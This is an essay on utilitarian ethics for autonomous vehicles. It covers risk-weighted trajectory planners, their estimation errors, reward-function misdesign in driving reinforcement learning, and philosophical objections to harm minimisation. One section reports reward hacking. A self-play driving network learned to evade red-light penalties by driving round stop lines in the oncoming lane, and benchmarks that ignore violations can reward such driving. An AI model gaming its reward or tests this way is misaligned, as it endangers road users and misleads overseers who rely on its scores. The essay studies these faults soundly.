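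If the risk estimates are right, an act utilitarian has no reason to adopt this limit, because it can only leave the best trajectory in place or remove it. It might still help as a safeguard against bad estimates. The order of the levels is harder to defend. Taken literally, it ranks a trajectory with a 30% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian above one that is certain to scrape a bollard at walking pace.

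The four terms can also conflict. If the worst collision from passing wide is a head-on crash with a harm of 0.9, and the worst from passing close is hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5, then maximin favours passing close and equality favours passing wide. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner along these lines in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that the planner takes some established principles out of context and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

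Geisslinger agrees that the principles conflict and argues that they should be combined for this reason. Each gives absurd results alone. If only equality mattered, for example, it would be better for two people to be certain of the worst possible injury than for only one of them to have a 10% chance of a slight one.

But a weighted sum only works if its terms are on comparable scales, and the maximin term is on a different scale because it ignores probability. Raising the harm to the power γ shrinks this term. To bring a harm of 0.5 down to one millionth, γ has to be about 20. A harm of 0.9 then becomes 0.12, or 120,000 millionths, so the mere possibility of a head-on crash outweighs every other risk in the example. Geisslinger chose γ to suit simulated scenarios in which the highest risks were above 0.3, so a much smaller power may have been enough there, whereas nearly all risks in ordinary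 driving are tiny.

### Tests in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner, with its principles weighted equally, in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic, and others are hand-designed to be dangerous. The researchers compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

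The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most risks were close to zero. Both planners that took account of risk did better than the standard planner for every group. The ethical planner kept the car's own risks close to those under the selfish planner and clearly reduced the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

In the simulated accidents, however, total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. This should lower confidence in the first result, because a planner that minimises a model's estimate of risk will tend to score well when the same model is used to evaluate it. The accidents are a more independent test, although the researchers still used their own curve to calculate the harm.

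In his thesis, Geisslinger also ran the Bayes, equality and maximin terms separately. The Bayes planner caused the least total harm, as an act utilitarian would hope. The equality planner caused more harm to the car's occupants and about the same to other road users overall, but noticeably less to vulnerable ones. The maximin planner produced the highest individual risks.

In all these tests, the other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did. A simulated driver could slowly run into the back of it when a real one would have braked. Because avoiding a collision was always up to the car, the responsibility term would have been meaningless, and the researchers left it out. The scenarios are also much harder than normal traffic. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad, the winning planners solved 36% of the problems in one phase and 50% in the other. So the results may show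 which planner handles hard situations better, but they can't show how many injuries it would prevent on real roads. According to TUM (2023), the researchers' university, the planner had run only in simulation when the paper came out, and tests on the research vehicle EDGAR were still to come.

### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues rightly object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead of her, the car may have a precise estimate of where both vehicles are going, but she doesn't, so the risk is low from the car's side and high from hers. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This is unfair, because its formula for the change in speed gives a cyclist far more harm than the car that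 hits her.

Their own planner can minimise any of three costs:

$$J_{\text{ego}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{o}\gamma_t R_t^{\text{car}\leftarrow o}, \qquad J_{\text{alt}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{o}\gamma_t R_t^{o\leftarrow\text{car}}, \qquad J_{\text{col}} = \frac{J_{\text{ego}}+J_{\text{alt}}}{2}$$

The egoistic cost is the sum of the risks to the car from every other road user *o*. The altruistic cost is the sum of the risks that the car poses to them, given how uncertain they are about its movements. The collective cost is the average of the two. *N* is the number of other road users, *w* sets the importance of risk relative to progress, and γ<sub>*t*</sub> (unrelated to the power in the maximin term) weights each risk by how far ahead in time it is.

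They ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the altruistic and collective costs, setting the other drivers' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%.

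Some scenarios show how this happened. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let the vehicle pass. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they couldn't, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. An act utilitarian should approve of this flexibility, since a manoeuvre that is harmless when other drivers expect it can be dangerous when it surprises them.

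The altruistic planner did worst overall. It gives no weight to the people inside the car, so it will accept a large increase in their risk in return for a tiny reduction in someone else's. The simulations roughly matched this, as the car's own risk rose a great deal while the risk to others was not consistently much lower than under the collective planner. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car gave way and travelled less far than the egoistic one, but on average it was still closer to the nearest vehicle.

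For an act utilitarian, ignoring the passengers is the same mistake as ignoring everyone else. Of the three costs, the collective cost is closest to the Munich planner's Bayes term, because it counts harm to both groups.

It is less certain how much harm the planner would prevent. The study reports risk costs rather than simulated injuries, and a planner that minimises the collective cost should score well on that measure. The researchers also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are almost no models of how other people predict a self-driving car. That uncertainty matters in real traffic because a surprised driver may swerve or be frightened. In the study, however, the other vehicles didn't react to the car, so their drivers' uncertainty could not affect whether a collision happened. Some of the 8.4 to 22.3% reduction may therefore be in how dangerous the car would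 have seemed to others. A utilitarian would put some value on that, but much less than on preventing injuries.

### Where the estimates can fail

Prediction is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Tolksdorf and colleagues also used Wale-Net, and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments ahead. When a prediction exceeded a set limit on acceleration, they replaced it with one from a simple model in which the road user keeps the same speed and rate of turn.

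An overconfident network can greatly underestimate the chance of a collision, because that chance comes from the thin ends of the bell curve. Suppose the network predicts a cyclist's sideways position with a standard deviation of 30 cm, and she would have to move 1.5 metres sideways for the car to hit her. The chance of that is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the true standard deviation is 40 cm, the chance is about 1 in 11,000, or about 300 times higher. Cyclists' positions may not follow a bell curve at all, since a cyclist who sees a pothole is likely to go round it on one side or the other.

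Errors that affect one group more than another can change which trajectory ranks best. In the overtaking example, the Bayes term is 9 millionths for passing close and 11 millionths for passing wide, so passing close ranks better. If the true risks to the cyclist are more than a third higher than estimated, passing wide has the lower total.

The harm models are crude, partly because the car has little information about the people in other vehicles, such as where they are sitting or what safety equipment they have. The Munich planner calculates one risk per road user, so a full bus counts the same as a car with only its driver. Its curve for serious injury never reaches zero, so even the gentlest contact carries some probability of one.

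Pickering and Burnham use a different model for the car's occupants. They treat the front of the car as a spring, with its stiffness set to match a more detailed computer model of the same car. The spring is less accurate, but simple enough for a car to use in the moments before a crash. Its output depends heavily on the speed at impact, which depends on the brakes. In their simulation, a car must choose between hitting a barrier and hitting a group of pedestrians. It travels at 20 m/s, starts braking 10 metres from the obstacle, and slows by 5 m/s every second, so it hits at 17.3 m/s, or 62 km/h. If it could brake as hard as a passenger car that stops from 100 km/h in three seconds, it would hit at about 53 km/h. An error in estimating the tyres' grip could therefore matter as much as an error in modelling the human body.

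Computing time limits how far engineers can improve these calculations. With 50 trajectories, 20 moments in each and ten other road users, a planner has to estimate 10,000 collision probabilities every time it plans, along with the harm each collision would cause. Geisslinger gives computing time as a reason for the two-second horizon, the simple harm formula and the approximate test for whether two vehicles overlap.

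Such shortcuts can go badly wrong. Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate probabilities on a fixed grid of points, and they note that a very narrow distribution can fall between the points. The calculated risk is then zero even if the car is about to crash. They prevent this by setting a minimum width for every distribution. Without this minimum, the planner could give its best score to a trajectory that leads straight into another vehicle, because the predicted distribution of that vehicle's position was too narrow for the grid to detect.

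None of these estimates covers people the sensors have missed. The Munich planner's Bayes term adds up the risks to detected road users, and the only uncertainty it includes is how they will move. Suppose the sensors miss one cyclist in 100,000, and the car then hits her with a harm of 0.4. That adds 4 millionths to the risk of every encounter with a cyclist, which is twice the cyclist's risk in the example when the car passes wide. The planner leaves out this risk, and it also has no term for people who are out of sight, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van.

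## What happens when the utility function is written wrongly?

The Munich planner scores trajectories with a formula that its engineers can read and adjust. Other developers train a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. The reward function serves as the utility function, and a mistake in it can affect everything the network learns.

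### How a car learns from rewards

At each step, often a tenth of a second, the network receives the positions and speeds of nearby objects and picks an action, such as braking or steering slightly left. The simulator moves everything forward, and the reward function returns a number, perhaps +0.25 for reaching a waypoint or −1 for a collision. After many drives, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher totals more likely. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training a network this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres with a system called Gigaflow. The same network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation, a method called self-play, and was trained without any human driving data.

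In symbols, the total for one drive τ and the value of a driving policy π are

$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)]$$

where *R* is the reward for taking action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> in situation *s*<sub>*t*</sub> and ending up in *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. *J* is expected utility again, with the total reward as the utility. Training searches for the policy with the highest *J*.

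These equations don't include the engineers' intentions. If the engineers forget to penalise driving on the pavement, the algorithm can't take their objection to it into account. A better algorithm won't help, because it only gets closer to the highest total that the faulty function allows.

### Crashing versus staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. They compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions they could score, seven gave the crash a higher total.

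One of the seven functions came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The function gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 of a point for the worst possible collision damage. On a 1 km trip, the parked car scored 0 and the car that crashed scored 501.

The other two functions ranked the drives correctly, but they could still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores 100, and a crash halfway scores −1,000. If the car completes *N* trips for every crash, it breaks even when

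$$100N - 1{,}000 = 0, \quad \text{so } N = 10.$$

The ten successful trips cover 100 km and the failed one covers 5 km, so the break-even is 105 km per collision. For a trip of length *L*, the general formula is

$$N = \frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}, \qquad \text{distance per collision} = \left(N+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)L.$$

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. To require 800,000 km per collision in the example, engineers would have to score a crash at about −8 million. The score depends on the benchmark, however. The paper also cites a rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, for which about −248,000 would be enough.

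Here are four of the nine functions, with the scores that Knox and colleagues estimated.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA town driving | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | None, as crashing beats parking |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | None, as crashing beats parking |
| Intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km per collision |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 | 1.02 km per collision |

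(For the crowd, the review prints −516 for the crash, which leaves out the penalty for speed. Its break-even figure is only correct with that penalty included, so the table uses −2,342.)

None of the nine functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- to 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as the reviewers estimated for such a driver, a figure they reached by multiplying the age group's crash rate by 37. They had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, but better assumptions are unlikely to close so large a gap. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, and they say it should not be judged by road standards.

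A car trained with a break-even of 105 km still scores more by avoiding crashes, so it won't necessarily crash every 105 km. The low penalty matters when safety conflicts with progress. In the example, a crash scores 1,100 points less than a successful trip. A manoeuvre that adds a 1-in-1,100 chance of crashing therefore raises the expected score if it gains more than one point, or 1% of the value of the trip.

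### Shaping, loopholes and bad measures

A car that has just started learning rarely reaches its destination, so a reward for arriving teaches it little. Engineers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. Several penalised leaving the centre of the lane, although a car should often do so to pass a cyclist. Another gave half a point for each overtake, minus a quarter of a point for each lane change and ten points for a collision. Forty overtakes with one lane change each would therefore offset a collision.

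Some reward shaping is much safer. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) rewards a car at each step for how much closer it has come to its next subgoal. If the car drives away, it loses the same amount, so driving in circles gains nothing. Without discounting, this reward can't change which of two routes to the same place scores higher.

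A car rewarded for distance covered in any direction can raise its total by driving away from its destination, which the designers did not intend. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that many common progress rewards have this loophole. Some researchers give a small bonus for every time step without a collision, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A parked car would collect that bonus for as long as the simulation ran.

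A network at the University of Tartu learned to exploit a more dangerous loophole. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained it in the style of Gigaflow and penalised it for crossing a stop line at a red light. The lines only covered the lane entering the intersection, so the network learned to drive round them in the oncoming lane. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. In most of the others, the light had turned red after the car crossed the line. CARLA counts that as a violation, but the training did not. Researchers usually call exploiting a loophole in this way "reward hacking". Knox and colleagues think the name unfairly blames the learner for correctly maximising a bad function.

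Engineers can also leave something out, which gives it a weight of zero. The Tartu map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers gave no penalty for failing to stop. Their network still stopped when another vehicle was approaching, but not reliably. In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. They also gave no reward for letting pedestrians cross, and the car stopped in 39% of the 64 tests with someone waiting at a crosswalk.

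The opposite mistake is to count something twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a function that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Hitting a concrete bollard may damage the car more than hitting a pedestrian would, so the double counting makes hitting the bollard look worse than it should relative to hitting the pedestrian.

A utility function can easily count delay more than once. Gigaflow penalises each time step, rewards speed and also discounts later rewards, as most training does. Discounting shrinks each reward by a fixed percentage for every time step before it arrives. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses 1% per tenth of a second, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 37% of its value and one a minute away keeps 0.2%. A car may therefore score more by running a long red light than by waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced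 this problem by keeping red lights to ten seconds or less in training and removing the time penalty while a car is stationary. They report that their cars also cope with longer lights. Utilitarians have no reason to think that an arrival loses most of its value in ten seconds, so this discounting is only a convenience for training.

Many of these mistakes are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Keeping a greater distance from other vehicles is usually safer, but a car that strongly maximises this distance may never join a busy road. The law also applies to developers. California makes companies report how many miles their test cars drive per "disengagement", when the human safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode switches off. A company could improve this figure by telling its drivers to intervene less, which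 could lead to more collisions. Simulated tests can have the same problem. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running a red light can improve a car's score on the nuPlan benchmark, which ignores such violations and rewards progress. In CARLA, running a red light lowers the score nearly as much as hitting another vehicle.

### When the penalty is too large

Setting the penalty at 8 million could prevent the network from learning to drive, because an untrained network drives almost at random. Suppose it crashes once per kilometre and earns its 100 points evenly over the 10 km trip, or 10 points per kilometre. Any collision penalty above 10 then makes driving worse than staying parked. The algorithm may correctly learn that this network shouldn't drive, and then the network never gets the practice that would make it safe.

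This may be one reason published penalties are so low. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A penalty that suits a car still learning to drive is far too small for one that rarely crashes, and a function tuned to one algorithm and a short training run may fail with a different algorithm or a longer run.

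Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a network that already drives reasonably well, or with a low penalty that is raised as the driving improves. In the example, the penalty would start below 10 and end at 8 million. As long as the penalty reaches its full value before training ends, the low early values don't change which policy counts as best.

A correct penalty is also hard to learn from because crashes become so rare. A car that crashes on average once in 800,000 km has about an 88% chance of driving 100,000 km without a crash, so a test of that length would usually show no difference between this car and a perfect one. Simulators help because they can cover much longer distances. At this crash rate, Gigaflow's 1.6 billion km would include about 2,000 crashes.

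### Reward functions of 2025 and 2026

Sisask and colleagues publish enough numbers for the indifference test. Their cars earn 0.25 for each waypoint, and the waypoints are on average five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision with another vehicle costs

$$C(1+0.1v)$$

where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second and *C* varies between 0 and 1 during training. The researchers set *C* to 1 when they evaluated the network. At 50 km/h a collision then costs 2.39 points, and the car earns 3.6 points per kilometre. The break-even is 2.39 / 3.6, or about 0.66 km per collision. (The smaller rewards, for things like lane position, would change this by about a tenth.) The strictest function in the 2021 review managed 1.02 km.

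This function also ranks the crash above the parked car, but only if the trip is long enough. On the longest training route, with eight waypoints, a crash halfway scores −1.39, so parking is better. On a 10 km trip, a crash halfway scores about +15.6, because the car has collected 18 points on the way, so the crash ranks higher. At these values a collision cancels 48 seconds of progress, whereas at the official US values one serious injury cancels about four million minutes.

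Other recent utility functions do little better. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. If a crash ended the trip, driving would break even with staying parked at one collision every 1.25 trip lengths, or every 12.5 km for 10 km trips. But cars in the simulation keep going after a collision, so a car that hits someone and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, which is more than it would score by staying parked.

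*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, three successful trips offset hitting five pedestrians. A separate limit on risk could still rule out such driving.

*Beyond Policy Support* scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives −5 to any stretch with a collision. If full progress earns one point per step, a perfect stretch earns about 27.5, more than five times the size of the collision penalty. The method also applies separate penalties during training, so the reward isn't the only influence on how the car drives.

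*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) penalizes some failures less when they happen near the goal. A crash near the destination injures people just as badly, though the smaller penalty may help the car learn early in training. The paper also uses a progress reward to guide the car during that stage. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two networks that differ only in their reward. The simple reward covers collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, while the complex one uses six times the collision weight and adds terms such as lane alignment, comfort and speed.

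So most of the faults that Knox and colleagues found are still present in published research. The reward functions used in cars on public roads may be better, but companies rarely publish them.

The cars, however, drive much better than their reward functions suggest. With settings adjusted to prioritise safety, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. Sisask and colleagues' data help to explain why a modest penalty can be enough. During training, cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no visible difference. A car usually loses nothing by staying on the road, so it can learn to do so from even a small penalty.

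The size of the penalty matters more when safety requires a trade-off, such as waiting for a larger gap in traffic. It may also matter more on real roads, where uncertainty about hidden or undetected people makes small risks harder to avoid. Sisask and colleagues assumed perfect detection, yet they consider their collision rates too high for real traffic.

### Possible remedies

Knox and colleagues suggest giving every outcome a value in money, so that engineers don't have to invent weights. Governments already publish many of the necessary figures, including the value of a statistical life. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $5 to the passenger after other costs, and a crash costs $331,000, which is the truck and bus regulator's average for crashes that injure someone. The car then breaks even at 66,200 trips per crash, or 662,000 km, which is close to the American average for human drivers.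 If the trip is worth $50 because the passenger urgently needs a doctor, the break-even distance falls to about 66,000 km. An act utilitarian should accept this difference, since a more valuable trip justifies more risk. Human crash rates can therefore help check a reward function, but they can't determine the right penalty.

Expressing utility in money doesn't solve every measurement problem. Knox and colleagues describe a function that rewards the fraction of the route a car completes. The function gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Before anyone can put a price on being left halfway, someone has to work out how bad it is, which depends on where the passenger is and why she is travelling.

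Engineers could instead learn the reward from people's choices. In a common method, people watch two drives and say which is better, and the algorithm fits a reward function so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,G(B)-G(A)}}.$$

This could correct many ranking errors, such as preferring a crash to a parked car, but it is much worse at setting the size of a penalty. If a crash scores 10 points less than parking, the formula already predicts that people will choose parking 99.995% of the time, so their answers would be almost the same whether the penalty was 10 or 8 million. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask about gambles, such as whether a trip is worth a 1-in-80,000 chance of a crash, and few people have reliable intuitions about such small risks. As Knox and colleagues point out, there is also no obvious way to check a learned reward without already knowing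 the right one, though their tests can catch some mistakes.

Some researchers use human driving to correct the car's behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and coordinate badly with people, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested cars in traffic that followed a standard driver model. Among cars trained on 100 maps, half an hour of human driving data cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Cars trained on 50,000 maps without any human data had a rate of 3.8%, so more varied practice helped far more. Imitating people also teaches a car their bad habits, such as speeding.

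A strict priority ordering avoids exchange rates. The car compares its options by safety first and considers speed or comfort only to break ties, so no amount of progress can make up for a crash. But a car that followed this ordering exactly would never set off, just like one that only minimises casualties. In practice, engineers have to decide what level of risk counts as safe enough, and choosing that level implicitly sets an exchange rate between safety and progress.

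Safety checks on a learned planner work in a similar way. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that its learned system proposes several trajectories and that a separate layer screens them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. This screening can stop a network from acting on a badly written reward, but only if the checks cover the danger involved. A check for collisions wouldn't necessarily stop a truck from cutting off an ambulance.

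Penalties for side effects are meant to cover harms that nobody thought to list. Knox and colleagues mention a proposal to penalise a system for its impact on its surroundings in general. For a car, engineers could compare how traffic moves with and without it, and subtract points for every driver it forces to brake and every pedestrian it makes wait. The car would then lose points for blocking the ambulance, even if its reward function had no term for ambulances.

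However, the reviewers warn that such penalties could have the same problems as reward shaping. A car that stops to shield a fallen cyclist from traffic has a large impact on other drivers, so the penalty would discourage it from helping. An act utilitarian would want to penalise only harmful effects, but to separate those from the good ones, engineers would need much of the list of harms they were trying to avoid writing.

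## Is it acceptable to minimise total harm whoever bears it?

Even if a car reliably picked the movement with the least expected harm, many people would object to some of its choices. A total measures how much harm there is, but not who suffers it, whether they were already in danger, or who created the danger.

A car with one passenger comes round a bend and can't stop before reaching five people standing in the road. If it carries on, it will kill all five. If it swerves right, it will mount the pavement and kill a woman walking there. If it swerves left, it will hit a wall and kill the passenger. An act utilitarian who knows nothing else about these people would call the two swerves equally good, and both far better than carrying on.

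### One person's loss and another's gain

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians overlook the separateness of persons. A sensible person will accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole population, and accept a loss to one person whenever others gain more. But a woman on the pavement gets nothing in return when a car kills her to save five strangers, so the larger total benefit is not enough to justify killing her.

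This argument doesn't show that numbers are irrelevant, because the five are separate persons too, each with as much to lose as she has. The objection is more troubling when one large loss is weighed against many tiny ones. At the official US values, one death counts as much as 628,000 hours of travel, so saving ten seconds for each of about 226 million people would outweigh it, even though hardly any of them would notice. A utilitarian can reply that people accept such trades all the time, since almost nobody wants a 20 km/h limit on every road, even though it would save many lives.

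Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, try to design a car that doesn't add up harms to different people. Each road user has a claim on the car's behaviour, which is stronger the worse their injury would be, and the car acts on the strongest claim. No number of sprained wrists could then outweigh a death. Taken strictly, this rule also gives the car no reason to prefer one death to five, because none of the five people has a stronger claim than the one person. Evans and colleagues also want the car to satisfy as many claims as possible, which seems to make the number of people harmed matter again.

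### Killing someone who was safe

The woman on the pavement can also complain that she was in no danger until the car turned towards her. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, compare her position with John Harris's "survival lottery". In Harris's thought experiment, doctors have perfected organ transplants. Whenever one healthy person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer draws a number at random, and doctors kill the person who holds it. Fewer people die overall, and everyone has a better chance of a long life, but most people think the scheme is plainly wrong. Hübner and White argue that if fewer deaths can't justify the lottery, they can't justify swerving onto the pavement either.

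They find two explanations of what the lottery gets wrong. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, distinguished the duty not to harm people from the duty to help them. The duty not to harm is normally stronger, however many people need help. Judith Jarvis Thomson looked instead at the claims people have in a particular situation. In one of her cases, a trolley is heading for five railway workers who were warned of the danger and receive extra pay for it. A picnicker is on the side track at the invitation of the mayor, who said it was safe. Thomson thought that the mayor should not turn the trolley, although turning it would mean four fewer deaths.

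Hübner and White conclude that a car should give special protection to anyone "uninvolved" in a crash and minimise harm only among the rest. They leave open which of two meanings "uninvolved" should have, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Person | Foot: unharmed if the car does not swerve? | Thomson: a fair expectation of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Woman on the pavement | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
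| Motorcyclist in the next lane | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Pedestrian on a pavement towards which the car is already skidding | Involved | Uninvolved |
| The car's passenger, at the bend | Uninvolved | Involved |

Under the first meaning, the car is not allowed to swerve at the bend, because the passenger would survive if it hit the five people. Under the second, it should probably hit the wall, since the passenger chose to travel by car and benefits from it. The first meaning would therefore lead to four more deaths than the second.

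The first meaning also depends on treating the five deaths as something the car merely allows. Foot herself thought that the driver of a runaway trolley has a duty not to kill anyone on either track, and should therefore steer towards the smaller number. Hübner and White suggest that the designer of a car's software is more like a bystander near a switch. This is hard to accept, because a bystander didn't set the trolley moving, whereas the manufacturer put the car on the road. If the car drives into five people, the manufacturer's product has killed them.

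Ordinary risk is a problem for both meanings. A driver in the oncoming lane would be safe if the car stayed behind a cyclist, but overtaking gives him a few-in-a-million chance of serious injury. A pedestrian who expects to be safe on the pavement runs a slight risk from every passing car. If no benefit to others could justify imposing risk on the uninvolved, cars could hardly drive. Hübner and White claim that fixed constraints cope better with uncertainty than calculation does, but someone would still have to decide how much risk counts as a violation. A utilitarian would want to set that threshold by its consequences.

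### Dangers that someone created

The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, gives the example of a driver who plays "chicken" with a self-driving car by heading straight for it on the wrong side of the road. Suppose there are two joyriders in his car and one passenger in the self-driving car, which can avoid the crash only by driving into a ravine. Minimising deaths would mean killing the passenger to save the two people who caused the emergency.

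This objection rests on the principle that people who knowingly create a danger have a weaker claim to protection from it. The Ethics Centre suggests that harm minimisation may need an adjustment for who is breaking the law. The responsibility term in the Munich planner is one such adjustment. If it halved the weight of each joyrider's death, two joyriders would count the same as the passenger, but three would still outweigh her. Reducing the weight of their deaths would therefore not satisfy someone who thinks the passenger has a right not to die for their amusement.

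Fault is a poor reason to give someone's harm much less weight, however. The five people at the bend might be drunk, or they might be giving first aid to someone who has collapsed, and a car can detect where they are standing much more easily than it can find out why. A child who chases a ball into the road creates the danger just as the joyriders do, but almost nobody thinks that her death matters less. Even a pedestrian who is clearly at fault for crossing against a red light usually deserves a fine at most.

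For an act utilitarian, fault matters only through its effects. If reckless drivers learn that self-driving cars will always get out of their way, more of them will drive recklessly, which is a reason to protect the passenger. But this reason does not apply if the joyriders' behaviour is so unusual that nobody will copy it.

### The helmet case

Minimising harm can also put careful people in more danger. In Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive. For the same reason, it would crash into the vehicle with the better safety rating. Goodall expects many people to find this unfair, because the car singles out those who paid for safety.

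Goodall also quotes an analysis of American crash data which found that a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one in a collision between two similar cars. If a car minimising total harm could detect drunkenness and had to hit one of the two drivers, it would therefore hit the sober one.

Suppose a city has 1,000 riders with helmets and 1,000 without. In 100 emergencies a year, a self-driving car must hit either a rider with a helmet or one without. A rider with a helmet has a 20% chance of dying when hit, and a rider without one has a 50% chance.

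| What the cars do | Helmeted deaths | Unhelmeted deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Minimise expected deaths | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Minimise expected deaths, after all riders give up helmets | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Minimising deaths saves 15 lives a year at first, but doubles the risk to riders with helmets. In these emergencies, a rider could remove that risk by taking his helmet off. If every rider did so, more people would die than if the cars had picked at random, and riders would also have no helmets in their other crashes.

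Few riders would respond so strongly, since most of their crashes would have nothing to do with such a choice. But the example shows that the unfairness and the bad incentive are separate complaints. A utilitarian has to take the incentive into account. If riders ignored the policy and kept their helmets on, the bad incentive would disappear, and the utilitarian would have to say that the helmeted riders' sense of unfairness matters only as far as it makes people unhappy.

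### Choosing before the crash

The best-known utilitarian reply asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. The economist John Harsanyi supposed that someone choosing between ways to distribute goods has an equal chance of ending up in each of *N* positions. Her expected utility is then the same as the average:

$$EU=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}U_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}U_i$$

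A self-interested person would therefore choose what a utilitarian would choose. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the seven people at the bend has a 5 in 7 chance of dying if the car carries on, and a 1 in 7 chance if it swerves either way. She would want it to swerve, although she might turn out to be the woman on the pavement.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whose argument Hübner and White set out in detail, apply similar reasoning to the question of who should choose a car's crash settings. If owners choose, each does better by protecting the people in their own car, whatever the others do. With invented figures, one owner's yearly risk of death, in millionths, might look like this:

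| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises harm | 20 | 40 |
| Her car protects its occupants | 10 | 30 |

An owner whose car protects its occupants lowers her own risk by 10, whatever other owners choose. But if every owner does this, each has a risk of 30, instead of the 20 each would have if all cars minimised total harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that even selfish owners should want the government to make harm minimisation compulsory.

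This reply helps to answer the separateness objection because it justifies the policy to each person separately. But it assumes that everyone is about equally likely to be in each position, and people often know a good deal about which position they will be in. A man who walks everywhere can be fairly sure that he won't be the passenger. The riders with helmets know that minimising deaths doubles their risk, so the policy isn't in their interest, though it would have been if they hadn't known about their helmets.

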